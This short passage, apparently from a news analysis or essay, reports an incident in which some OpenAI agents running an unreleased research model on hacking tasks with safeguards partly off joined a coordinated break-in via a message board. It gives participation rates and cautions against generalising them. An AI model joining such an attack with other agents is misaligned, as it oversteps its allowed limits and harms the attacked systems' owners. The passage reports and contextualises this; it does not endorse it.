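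The break-in is better evidence than a story because it happened and investigators can count how many agents took part. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, about 3.5 per cent joined the attack. Among the 533 that had already been using the message board for several hours, more than 90 per cent joined. But news reports, like stories, tend to be about things that go wrong. Most of the agents ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and all of them were doing hacking tasks with some of the normal safeguards off, so neither percentage applies to ordinary chatbot use.
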